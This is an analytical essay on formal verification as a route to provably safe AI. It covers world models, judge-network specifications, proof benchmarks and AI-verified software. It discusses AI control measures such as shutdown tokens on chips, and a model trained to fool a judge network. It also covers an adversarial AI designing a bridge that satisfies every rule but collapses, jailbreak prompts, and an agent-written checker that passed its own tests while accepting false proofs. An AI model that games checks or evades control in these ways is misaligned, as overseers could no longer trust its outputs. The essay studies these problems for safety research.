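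On the second premise, Tegmark and Omohundro point to a Metamath checker that is only 300 lines long and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People would need to understand the checker and the specification, but not the AI or its proof. But checking an enormous proof still takes a long time.

Specifying safety is harder. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with help from AI. They would start with properties that are easy to state, such as a requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and leave "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

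They base the fourth premise on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find out how. This is correct for a fully described machine, but as with ReLU networks, the proof may be far too long to write down. A failed search for a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe, and the premise is useful only if engineers can find designs with short proofs.

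### Proofs about the network, its outputs or its surroundings

Most of these researchers do not expect to prove theorems about the weights of a large network. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for this, and they expect powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks. A network would learn a task, and an AI would then rewrite what the network had learned as ordinary code with a proof attached. They think the code could run as efficiently as the network, because networks are better than other programs at learning a task but not at carrying it out. Chips would not run any powerful program that lacked a proof.

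This plan depends on extracting what a network has learned, and the slow progress on AlgZoo suggests that this is very hard. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need to reach the level of AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. The two suggest having a second AI analyse the first one's weights instead. Training a network also requires running it, so the chips would need an exemption for networks in training, which are the unproven systems that the plan is meant to keep off powerful hardware.

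Dalrymple and colleagues allow the guarantee to cover either the AI or only its outputs. In the second case, the AI might propose a plan for running a power grid together with a proof that the plan is safe. The operators would use the plan only if a checker accepted the proof, so nobody would need to understand the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model of the world in which an AI acts may be easier to understand than the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well.

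Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned its Safeguarded AI programme along these lines. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which sets out the agency's reasons for working in this area, Dalrymple concedes that formally verifying a fully general AI "may be impossible". He proposes using such an AI to write specifications for ambitious tasks and then produce solutions that can be certified. Gross also told Filan that it makes much more sense to prove things about an AI's outputs than about the AI itself.

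Other proofs would cover the equipment around an AI. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest chips that stop working unless they keep receiving fresh digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut an AI down by withholding the tokens. The theorem would be about the chip, so it would be the same whatever network ran on it.

### World models and Dickson's objections

A robustness proof relates a network's inputs to its outputs, but safety usually depends on what happens after the output. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that guarantees the AI meets the specification. For an AI that recommends medical treatments, the world model would have to include the human body.

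"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody understands ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited rank higher, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics rank above those.

The guarantee can be no more reliable than the model. Suppose an AI is proved safe for n steps according to the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the AI is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An AI that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps in a year. If ε is one in a billion, the guaranteed probability of safety for the year is 96.9 percent. If ε is one in a million, it falls to about 1 in 50 trillion.

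Andrew Dickson, who wrote a detailed critique of the proposal, expects at best guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour over short periods. One of his reasons is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Omohundro replied that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that a proof does not have to simulate every particle. His example is a weight on a spring. Its total energy,

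E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

stays constant, where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The distance can therefore never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight keeps moving. This is a good example of how a proof can cover unlimited time, but nobody knows of a similar quantity that limits what a person, an economy or a large neural network will do.

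*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on a different worry, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems less serious than the amount of computation required, because even if the present equations are exactly right, nobody can use them to calculate how a person will react to a message.

A model also needs observed facts to start from. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even with perfect physics, we could not tell whether a molecule is toxic without observing facts about human cells. Small errors in such facts can grow over time. If an error doubles every second, an uncertainty of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself after 20 seconds.

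Their answer is to include the uncertainty in the model. For instance, the model could list a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier would have to show that the AI is safe for all of them. This avoids false precision but makes the theorem harder to prove. A range that includes everything a person might do with a piece of advice will include using harmless advice to hurt somebody.

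Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough for good models to exist. But a proof of safety has to cover every plan the AI might choose, while an AI carrying out a harmful plan needs to predict the results of only that plan and can correct its mistakes along the way.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can formally model the most worrying threats, for example by determining whether a DNA sequence could harm people. Omohundro replied that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse to make any sequence without a digital signature from a body that had approved it. The theorem would then be only that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence, assuming that forging a signature takes too much computation to be practical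 and that the physical machine matches its design. Such a machine would be safer than one that makes whatever its owner orders. But the approving body would still have to judge whether each sequence is harmful, and it could approve a dangerous one by mistake.

Omohundro similarly suggests that Lean could check that an AI's bridge design follows all the rules that engineers use. Critics replied that these rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. An AI that wanted a bridge to collapse could search for a design that satisfied every rule and still fell down. Omohundro agrees that today's rules are not enough against such an adversary, and wants proofs that cover every attack available to it. Such proofs again require a model of what the adversary can do.

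Dickson's remaining objection is that although formal methods have existed for decades, few engineers use them. Dalrymple reports that fewer than 0.4 percent of papers at top AI conferences contain keywords related to mathematical proof or similar methods. Chip designers have a strong incentive to find errors before manufacturing, but they prove only parts of a chip correct and test the rest by simulation. Omohundro accepts that this limited use is some evidence of difficulty. He thinks engineers rarely use formal methods partly because of the labour involved and partly because testing works well enough when nobody is attacking the system.

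Dickson expected AI to come too late to help much. AI provers have since greatly reduced the labour, as Sergey's verification of part of the Move language showed, which weakens this objection. The objection about world models is as strong as before, because finding proofs faster doesn't show which equations describe a patient or a society.

### A judge network as the specification

A chatbot should not give harmful advice, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its weights.

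One way around the problem is to let a second network decide what counts as harmful. Gross suggested a specification of this kind to Filan as a very weak proxy for safety. Let M(x) be the answer that model M gives to prompt x, and let J be a judge network that rates answers. The specification is then:

for every prompt x of at most 100 tokens, J rates M(x) harmless.

This is precise enough to write in Lean once the weights of both networks are available. It also needs a rule for how M chooses each token. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random, and almost any token has some chance of being picked, so almost any text is a possible answer, including texts that J would reject. The simplest solution is to require M to always choose the most likely token.

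If there are 50,000 possible tokens, the number of prompts of exactly 100 tokens is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

Shorter prompts add almost nothing to this total. Merging prompts that differ only in capitalisation, as Gross suggested, would help little. Even if every token had a counterpart that differed only in capitalisation, merging would divide the number of cases by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and leave 10⁴⁴⁰. The proof would have to cover almost all the prompts by general reasoning.

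It would also have to cover two networks, M and J. M runs 300 times to write a 300-token answer, and each run depends on the tokens chosen before it. The proof has to bound what M can write over all these runs and then show that J accepts every text within those bounds. If the bounds are too loose, they will include texts that J would reject but M would never write, and the proof will fail.

Even if the proof succeeded, M could still give a dangerous answer that J wrongly accepts. If J wrongly rejects M's harmless answer to even one of the 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts, the theorem is false and no prover can prove it. At least one such mistake seems very likely, because most of these prompts are meaningless strings, which may lead to strange answers.

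Developers could train M until J stopped rejecting its answers, but M might then learn to write harmful answers that J fails to recognise. Dalrymple and colleagues call this problem Goodhart's law and warn that a measure can work well in normal situations but fail once a system is optimised to satisfy it.

A weaker theorem could allow a few rejections, for example by requiring only that J accept M's answers to at least 99.9999 percent of all prompts of up to 100 tokens. This would guarantee almost nothing about M's answers to the prompts people write. Suppose that about 30 tokens could sensibly come next at each point in an ordinary text. Then there would be about 30¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁴⁸, sensible prompts of 100 tokens, which is one in 10³²² of the total. M could give a harmful answer to every one of them and the theorem would still be true. Gross suggests choosing a set of inputs broad enough to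 include all the ones we care about. That works for a claim about every input, but in a claim about averages, the inputs we care about can be too small a share of the set to affect the result.

The original theorem is easy to prove if the system is designed for verification. Suppose a short program shows the user M's answer if J accepts it and otherwise shows a fixed refusal, which J also accepts. J then accepts everything the user sees. The proof has only these two cases and is valid for any M and J of any size. It avoids reasoning about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts, but it guarantees only that J accepts what the user sees. If J can't recognise instructions for making a poison, the user may receive them.

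### When a weak proxy is enough

Gross does not think anyone should trust J. He told Filan that the shorter a proof is, the less it matters if the theorem states the wrong property. A compact proof about M would show which parts of M cause J to approve its answers. Someone who studied the proof might learn something the theorem doesn't state, either that the answers look harmless because they are, or that M relies on a weakness in J.

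The two-case proof for the filter is about as compact as a proof can be, but it contains no information about how M works. Gross's argument therefore requires a theorem about M without a filter, so that the proof has to follow M's computation. He doesn't expect compact proofs of that kind for deployed large models.

Filan also argued that a very capable AI solves problems that people cannot, so any correct explanation of its answers would presumably have to include a lot of sophisticated problem-solving. Gross replied that a compact proof would then teach us how such problem-solving works in general. This made Filan more pessimistic, because a proof that revealed so much would probably be extremely hard to find. Gross agreed that pessimism was warranted.

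Gross also gives an example of a narrow theorem with broad consequences. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run any code through the browser, an attack known as remote code execution, could make it print. The theorem therefore rules out remote code execution and everything else an attacker might have used it to do. Gross adds that it would not be enough to prove that unwanted printing is very rare.

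For a language model, the closest equivalent to remote code execution is a prompt that makes the model obey any instruction, however harmful. A proof that M never writes the nonsense word "zorvex" would also prove that no such prompt exists for M, because an attacker with complete control over M's answers could make M write "zorvex".

But an attacker can cause harm without complete control. A prompt might get M to explain how to make a poison without letting the attacker influence whether M writes "zorvex". The browser theorem is powerful because one general ability, running arbitrary code, makes many different attacks possible. Nobody has shown that a language model's harmful answers depend on one ability in this way.

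The theorem could also be true for an uninteresting reason. A developer could add a filter that deletes "zorvex" from every answer, which would make the proof very short but M no safer. The browser example has the same weakness if the developer removes the printing function, since the attacker could still run code on a machine that can't print. The theorem supports Gross's conclusion only if it covers a system in which arbitrary code could print.

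Another difference is that a browser receives the user's click separately from the web page, so "unless the user clicks" has an exact meaning. A language model receives instructions and other text together. A useful model should be able to write "zorvex" when its user asks, so the theorem would have to make an exception for requests. Someone would then have to define when a text contains a request from the user, rather than one in a document the user pasted in.

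The analogy works better for an AI that acts through other software. A payment program could require the account's owner to press a physical button before any money leaves the account. A proof that the program enforces this would rule out every attack that makes payments through it without the button press. As with the DNA machine, however, the theorem would be about the software and would hold for any network connected to it.

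### What autoformalization can add

Autoformalization could translate "M never gives harmful advice" into the formula "for every prompt x, M(x) is not harmful." The structure would be right, but Lean cannot use the word "harmful" until someone defines it. The translator could leave it as a variable that stands for any property, but then the theorem would be false, because it would have to hold even if "harmful" applied to every text. The judge J is one possible definition. Dalrymple and colleagues' list of possible kinds of specification includes logical formulas that use neural networks for concepts people can't define.

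A specification for the whole system can sometimes avoid undefined words like "pedestrian". "The car never hits anything" refers only to the positions of objects, so a translator could formalize it if it had a formal model of the road. But proving it requires knowing how objects on the road produce the images that the car's network receives. Without a definition of which images show a pedestrian, the world model is missing that information.

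AI can also help people decide what a specification should say. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two of them give different results. For example, a harmful answer might be defined as advice that would probably injure someone if followed, or as any answer that says how much of a medicine is dangerous. The first definition would allow an AI to tell a parent the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, but the second would not, and most people would prefer the first.

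If an AI proposed 1,024 definitions and each such question eliminated half of them, ten questions would leave one. This could make a vague idea precise much faster than people could without help. But the choice between definitions depends on people's answers, and people may disagree about difficult cases. The procedure also cannot find a good definition if none of the 1,024 is good.

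## Proving the program an AI writes instead of the AI

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) returns to his earlier plan with Omohundro to turn what a network has learned into verified code. He proposes that developers stop deploying their most powerful networks and use them only to discover algorithms and write programs that come with proofs.

### Vericoding

In what Tegmark calls vericoding, a person writes a formal specification, and a language model writes both the code and a proof that the code satisfies the specification. In vibe coding, the model works from a plain-language request and writes code without a proof.

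Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, include a task about adding binary numbers. A number is a list of 0s and 1s that begins with the ones digit, so [1, 1] is 3 and [1, 0, 1] is 5. The specification defines value(v), the number that the list v represents. It asks for a function add such that, for any two lists v and w of 0s and 1s, add(v, w) is also a list of 0s and 1s and

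value(add(v, w)) = value(v) + value(w).

The model is free to choose the method. Suppose it adds digit by digit and carries, as children learn to do. To prove by induction that this works, it helps to make the claim slightly more general: if c is the carry from the previous digit, the result has the value value(v) + value(w) + c. Let a and b be the first digits, and v′ and w′ the rest of the two lists. The method writes a digit s and carries c′, where a + b + c = s + 2c′. If the claim holds for the shorter lists, the whole result has the value

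s + 2(value(v′) + value(w′) + c′) = a + b + c + 2(value(v′) + value(w′)) = value(v) + value(w) + c.

The claim about the carry is an invariant, because it holds at every digit. A proof that uses it can cover lists of any length in a few lines.

### The benchmark and later tests

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, earlier verification benchmarks and the documentation of numerical libraries. Most are for a single function, and a solution typically takes under 100 lines. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had five attempts on most of the tasks and received the error messages after each failure.

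The tasks use Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Dafny and Verus pass most proof steps to an automatic solver, so the model mainly supplies hints such as invariants. In Lean, the model has to write the proof itself.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Rust with Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
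| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

In his talk, Tegmark gives the figures in the last column as the success rates, although no single model did that well. He also reports that success on an easier task, proving existing Dafny code correct, rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year, but the 68 percent is one model's score and the 96 percent combines several models. The best single model reached 89 percent.

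Bursuc and colleagues think the models did badly in Lean mostly because their Lean training consisted of mathematics rather than software. If so, skill at mathematical proof doesn't automatically carry over to proofs about programs. In a sample of the successful solutions, they judged about 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent badly translated, so some of the proofs establish less than the task's author intended.

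Later scores come from different tests and don't form a single trend. *AlgoVeri* (2026) used tasks based on classical algorithms, and GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43 percent of them in Dafny but only 12 percent in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the original Lean tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, and the best model, GPT-5.4, solved 24.6 percent. By October 2026, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) had reported agents that solved all 100 tasks in a set drawn from existing Lean software projects, with up to eight tries at each. The code for those tasks already existed, so the agents had to write only the proofs.

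### From single functions to an operating system

*A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) tested five models on two projects in the proof assistant Rocq. One has 187 theorems about basic functions of the programming language Haskell. The other, Verdi, has 579 theorems about distributed systems. With one attempt per theorem and no error messages, the best models proved 52 percent of the Haskell theorems and 31 percent of Verdi's.

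The models relied heavily on lemmas that people had already written. Without the earlier part of the file and the other definitions and lemmas that the original proof used, o4-mini's success rate on Verdi fell from 30 to 8 percent. o4-mini proved one theorem in four steps, compared with 29 in the human proof, because the previous theorem in the file was its contrapositive. Despite its training in Lean, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did slightly worse on both projects than the general-purpose GPT-4o.

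Within a year, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) reported a far better result in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The model had up to thirty attempts per lemma and received Rocq's error messages after each one. A single lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove. But people had already chosen the lemmas and put them in a workable order. The original proofs are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

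The largest AI-assisted software proof of 2026 appears to be that of xv6, a small teaching operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified it with Claude Code in 102 days (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts CompCert, a verified compiler and an early landmark in the field, at 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years.

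Their main theorem is about what appears on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", for example, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. To prove this, they had to show that the kernel handles memory, interrupts, multiple processors and power failures correctly. They found 11 bugs while doing this. A machine that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran the system to confirm that it responds. The theorem doesn't rule out one program reading another's data. People did much of the design, and their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

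Another example is zlib, a widely used compression library that a general-purpose AI translated into Lean. The AI then proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under about a gigabyte returns the original (de Moura 2026, *Lean*). The theorem doesn't guarantee that compression makes files smaller. Random testing later found two bugs, both outside the verified code (sambowne and Spindler 2026, *Formally Verified Code*).

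An agent's own tests don't reliably show whether it has proved the right thing. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Claude agents wrote over 130,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust to build verified checkers for logic solvers' answers. One program passed all its author's checks even though its definitions allowed it to accept a false proof. Independent reviews and tests found this fault and several others. Neural network verifiers need the same kind of checker, so progress on software proofs should help fairly directly with this part of network verification.

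### Why programs suit provers

Gross told Filan that proofs about software contain less interesting reasoning than olympiad proofs but are much longer and more tedious. A typical one shows, case by case, that a program never reads past the end of a list. He says they usually need 10 to 100 lines of proof per line of code. At that rate, verifying the 30 million lines of Linux would take 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. The ratio for the xv6 kernel is about 240, partly because the proof goes down to the hardware level and also covers several programs that run on the kernel.

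Such lengths matter much less if a machine writes the proof. Gross thinks enough computing power could produce a proof about Linux, though proof assistants may need to become faster first. In his doctoral work, he found that one way of checking a proof would have taken over 4,000 millennia, and he blames this almost entirely on inefficiency in the proof assistant.

It also helps that programmers divide code into functions, each with a purpose they can usually state, because a proof can treat the functions separately. When a step fails, the proof assistant reports which step it was and what remained to be proved, so a model can repair that step. Early in 2025, Gross thought that models could explain why most programs work and that turning these explanations into exact proofs was mainly an engineering problem, a view that later results support.

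The hardest part is finding invariants. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects in Lean, with 90 minutes for each. When it wrote both code and proofs, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87 percent of the specifications but finished only 27 projects. The specifications it failed to prove typically depended on a few shared invariants that it never found, so even a prover that can write many proofs can get stuck on software. In finished projects, helper lemmas typically made up about 70 percent of the proof text, and nearly every project used some of them for several specifications.

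Agents that write the code can choose code that is easy to prove correct. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, but only 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. Vericoding therefore lets the prover influence whether a short proof exists, as well as search for one. A trained network's weights, by contrast, are fixed, and nobody has divided them into functions with known purposes. Success with software is therefore only weak evidence that provers will succeed with networks.

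### Tasks that have no known program

Gross prefers proofs about an AI's outputs because critical systems should be as predictable as possible. He would rather have a general model write a program for the critical part than use the model itself there. The program would need less computation to run and would be easier to prove things about. Tegmark similarly argues that if Yoshua Bengio invented a way to fly a rocket to the space station, we would ask him to write it as code and verify the code rather than put him at the controls.

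Filan objected that aircraft still have pilots and airports still have human controllers, apparently because people do these jobs better than any program we could verify. A system that people can't fully explain may therefore perform best even where the stakes are high. Gross agreed that this was plausible and said that we would then need AI systems that understand the complicated system well enough to explain why it behaves well.

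Recognising a dog in a photograph is a clearer example, because nobody has written an ordinary program that does it as well as a trained network. For tasks like this, the network has to stay in the system, and the proof can cover only the software around it. The xv6 theorem, for example, guarantees that any unverified program run in a restricted mode can't change any files except those it already had open. The program can still print any text, so the theorem wouldn't prevent a chatbot run this way from giving harmful advice.

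### Extracting a program from a network

If only a trained network can do a task, replacing it with code requires someone to work out how the network does it. Before attempting proofs about any complicated network, Gross recommends simplifying the network, extracting what one can understand, and having an AI write a new program on the same principles. Copying billions of weights into a program wouldn't help, because the network is already a program of that kind.

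ARC's work on the 432-parameter network is somewhat encouraging. ARC understood only part of the trained network but built a more accurate one by hand, so a replacement needn't reproduce everything in the original. But the network's task was to find the second-largest number, which any programmer could do with a few lines of code, without studying a network. The example therefore doesn't test whether interpretability can produce a program that nobody knew how to write, which the proposal requires.

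Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that people can extract grows with the network's intelligence. A superintelligent network would then be very good at analysing what it knows and exporting it as verified code. He offers no measurements, but supports the conjecture with an analogy to cats, which can't write code, and people, who can express a modest part of what they know in a language such as Python.

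In mathematics and software, stronger models have recently been writing more proofs and verified programs, which is some evidence for the conjecture. But this shows only that the amount of knowledge they can express is growing. The conjecture is about the share of their knowledge they can express, which could fall if the abilities they can't express grow faster. Similarly, a person can learn to recognise a thousand more faces without getting any better at writing a program to recognise them.

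One way to test the conjecture would be to have increasingly capable models write programs without trained weights for tasks that networks do well, such as telling dogs from cats. If the programs gradually caught up with the networks, the conjecture would look much stronger. Even then, people could read and test a program that tells dogs from cats, but they would have no specification to prove it against.
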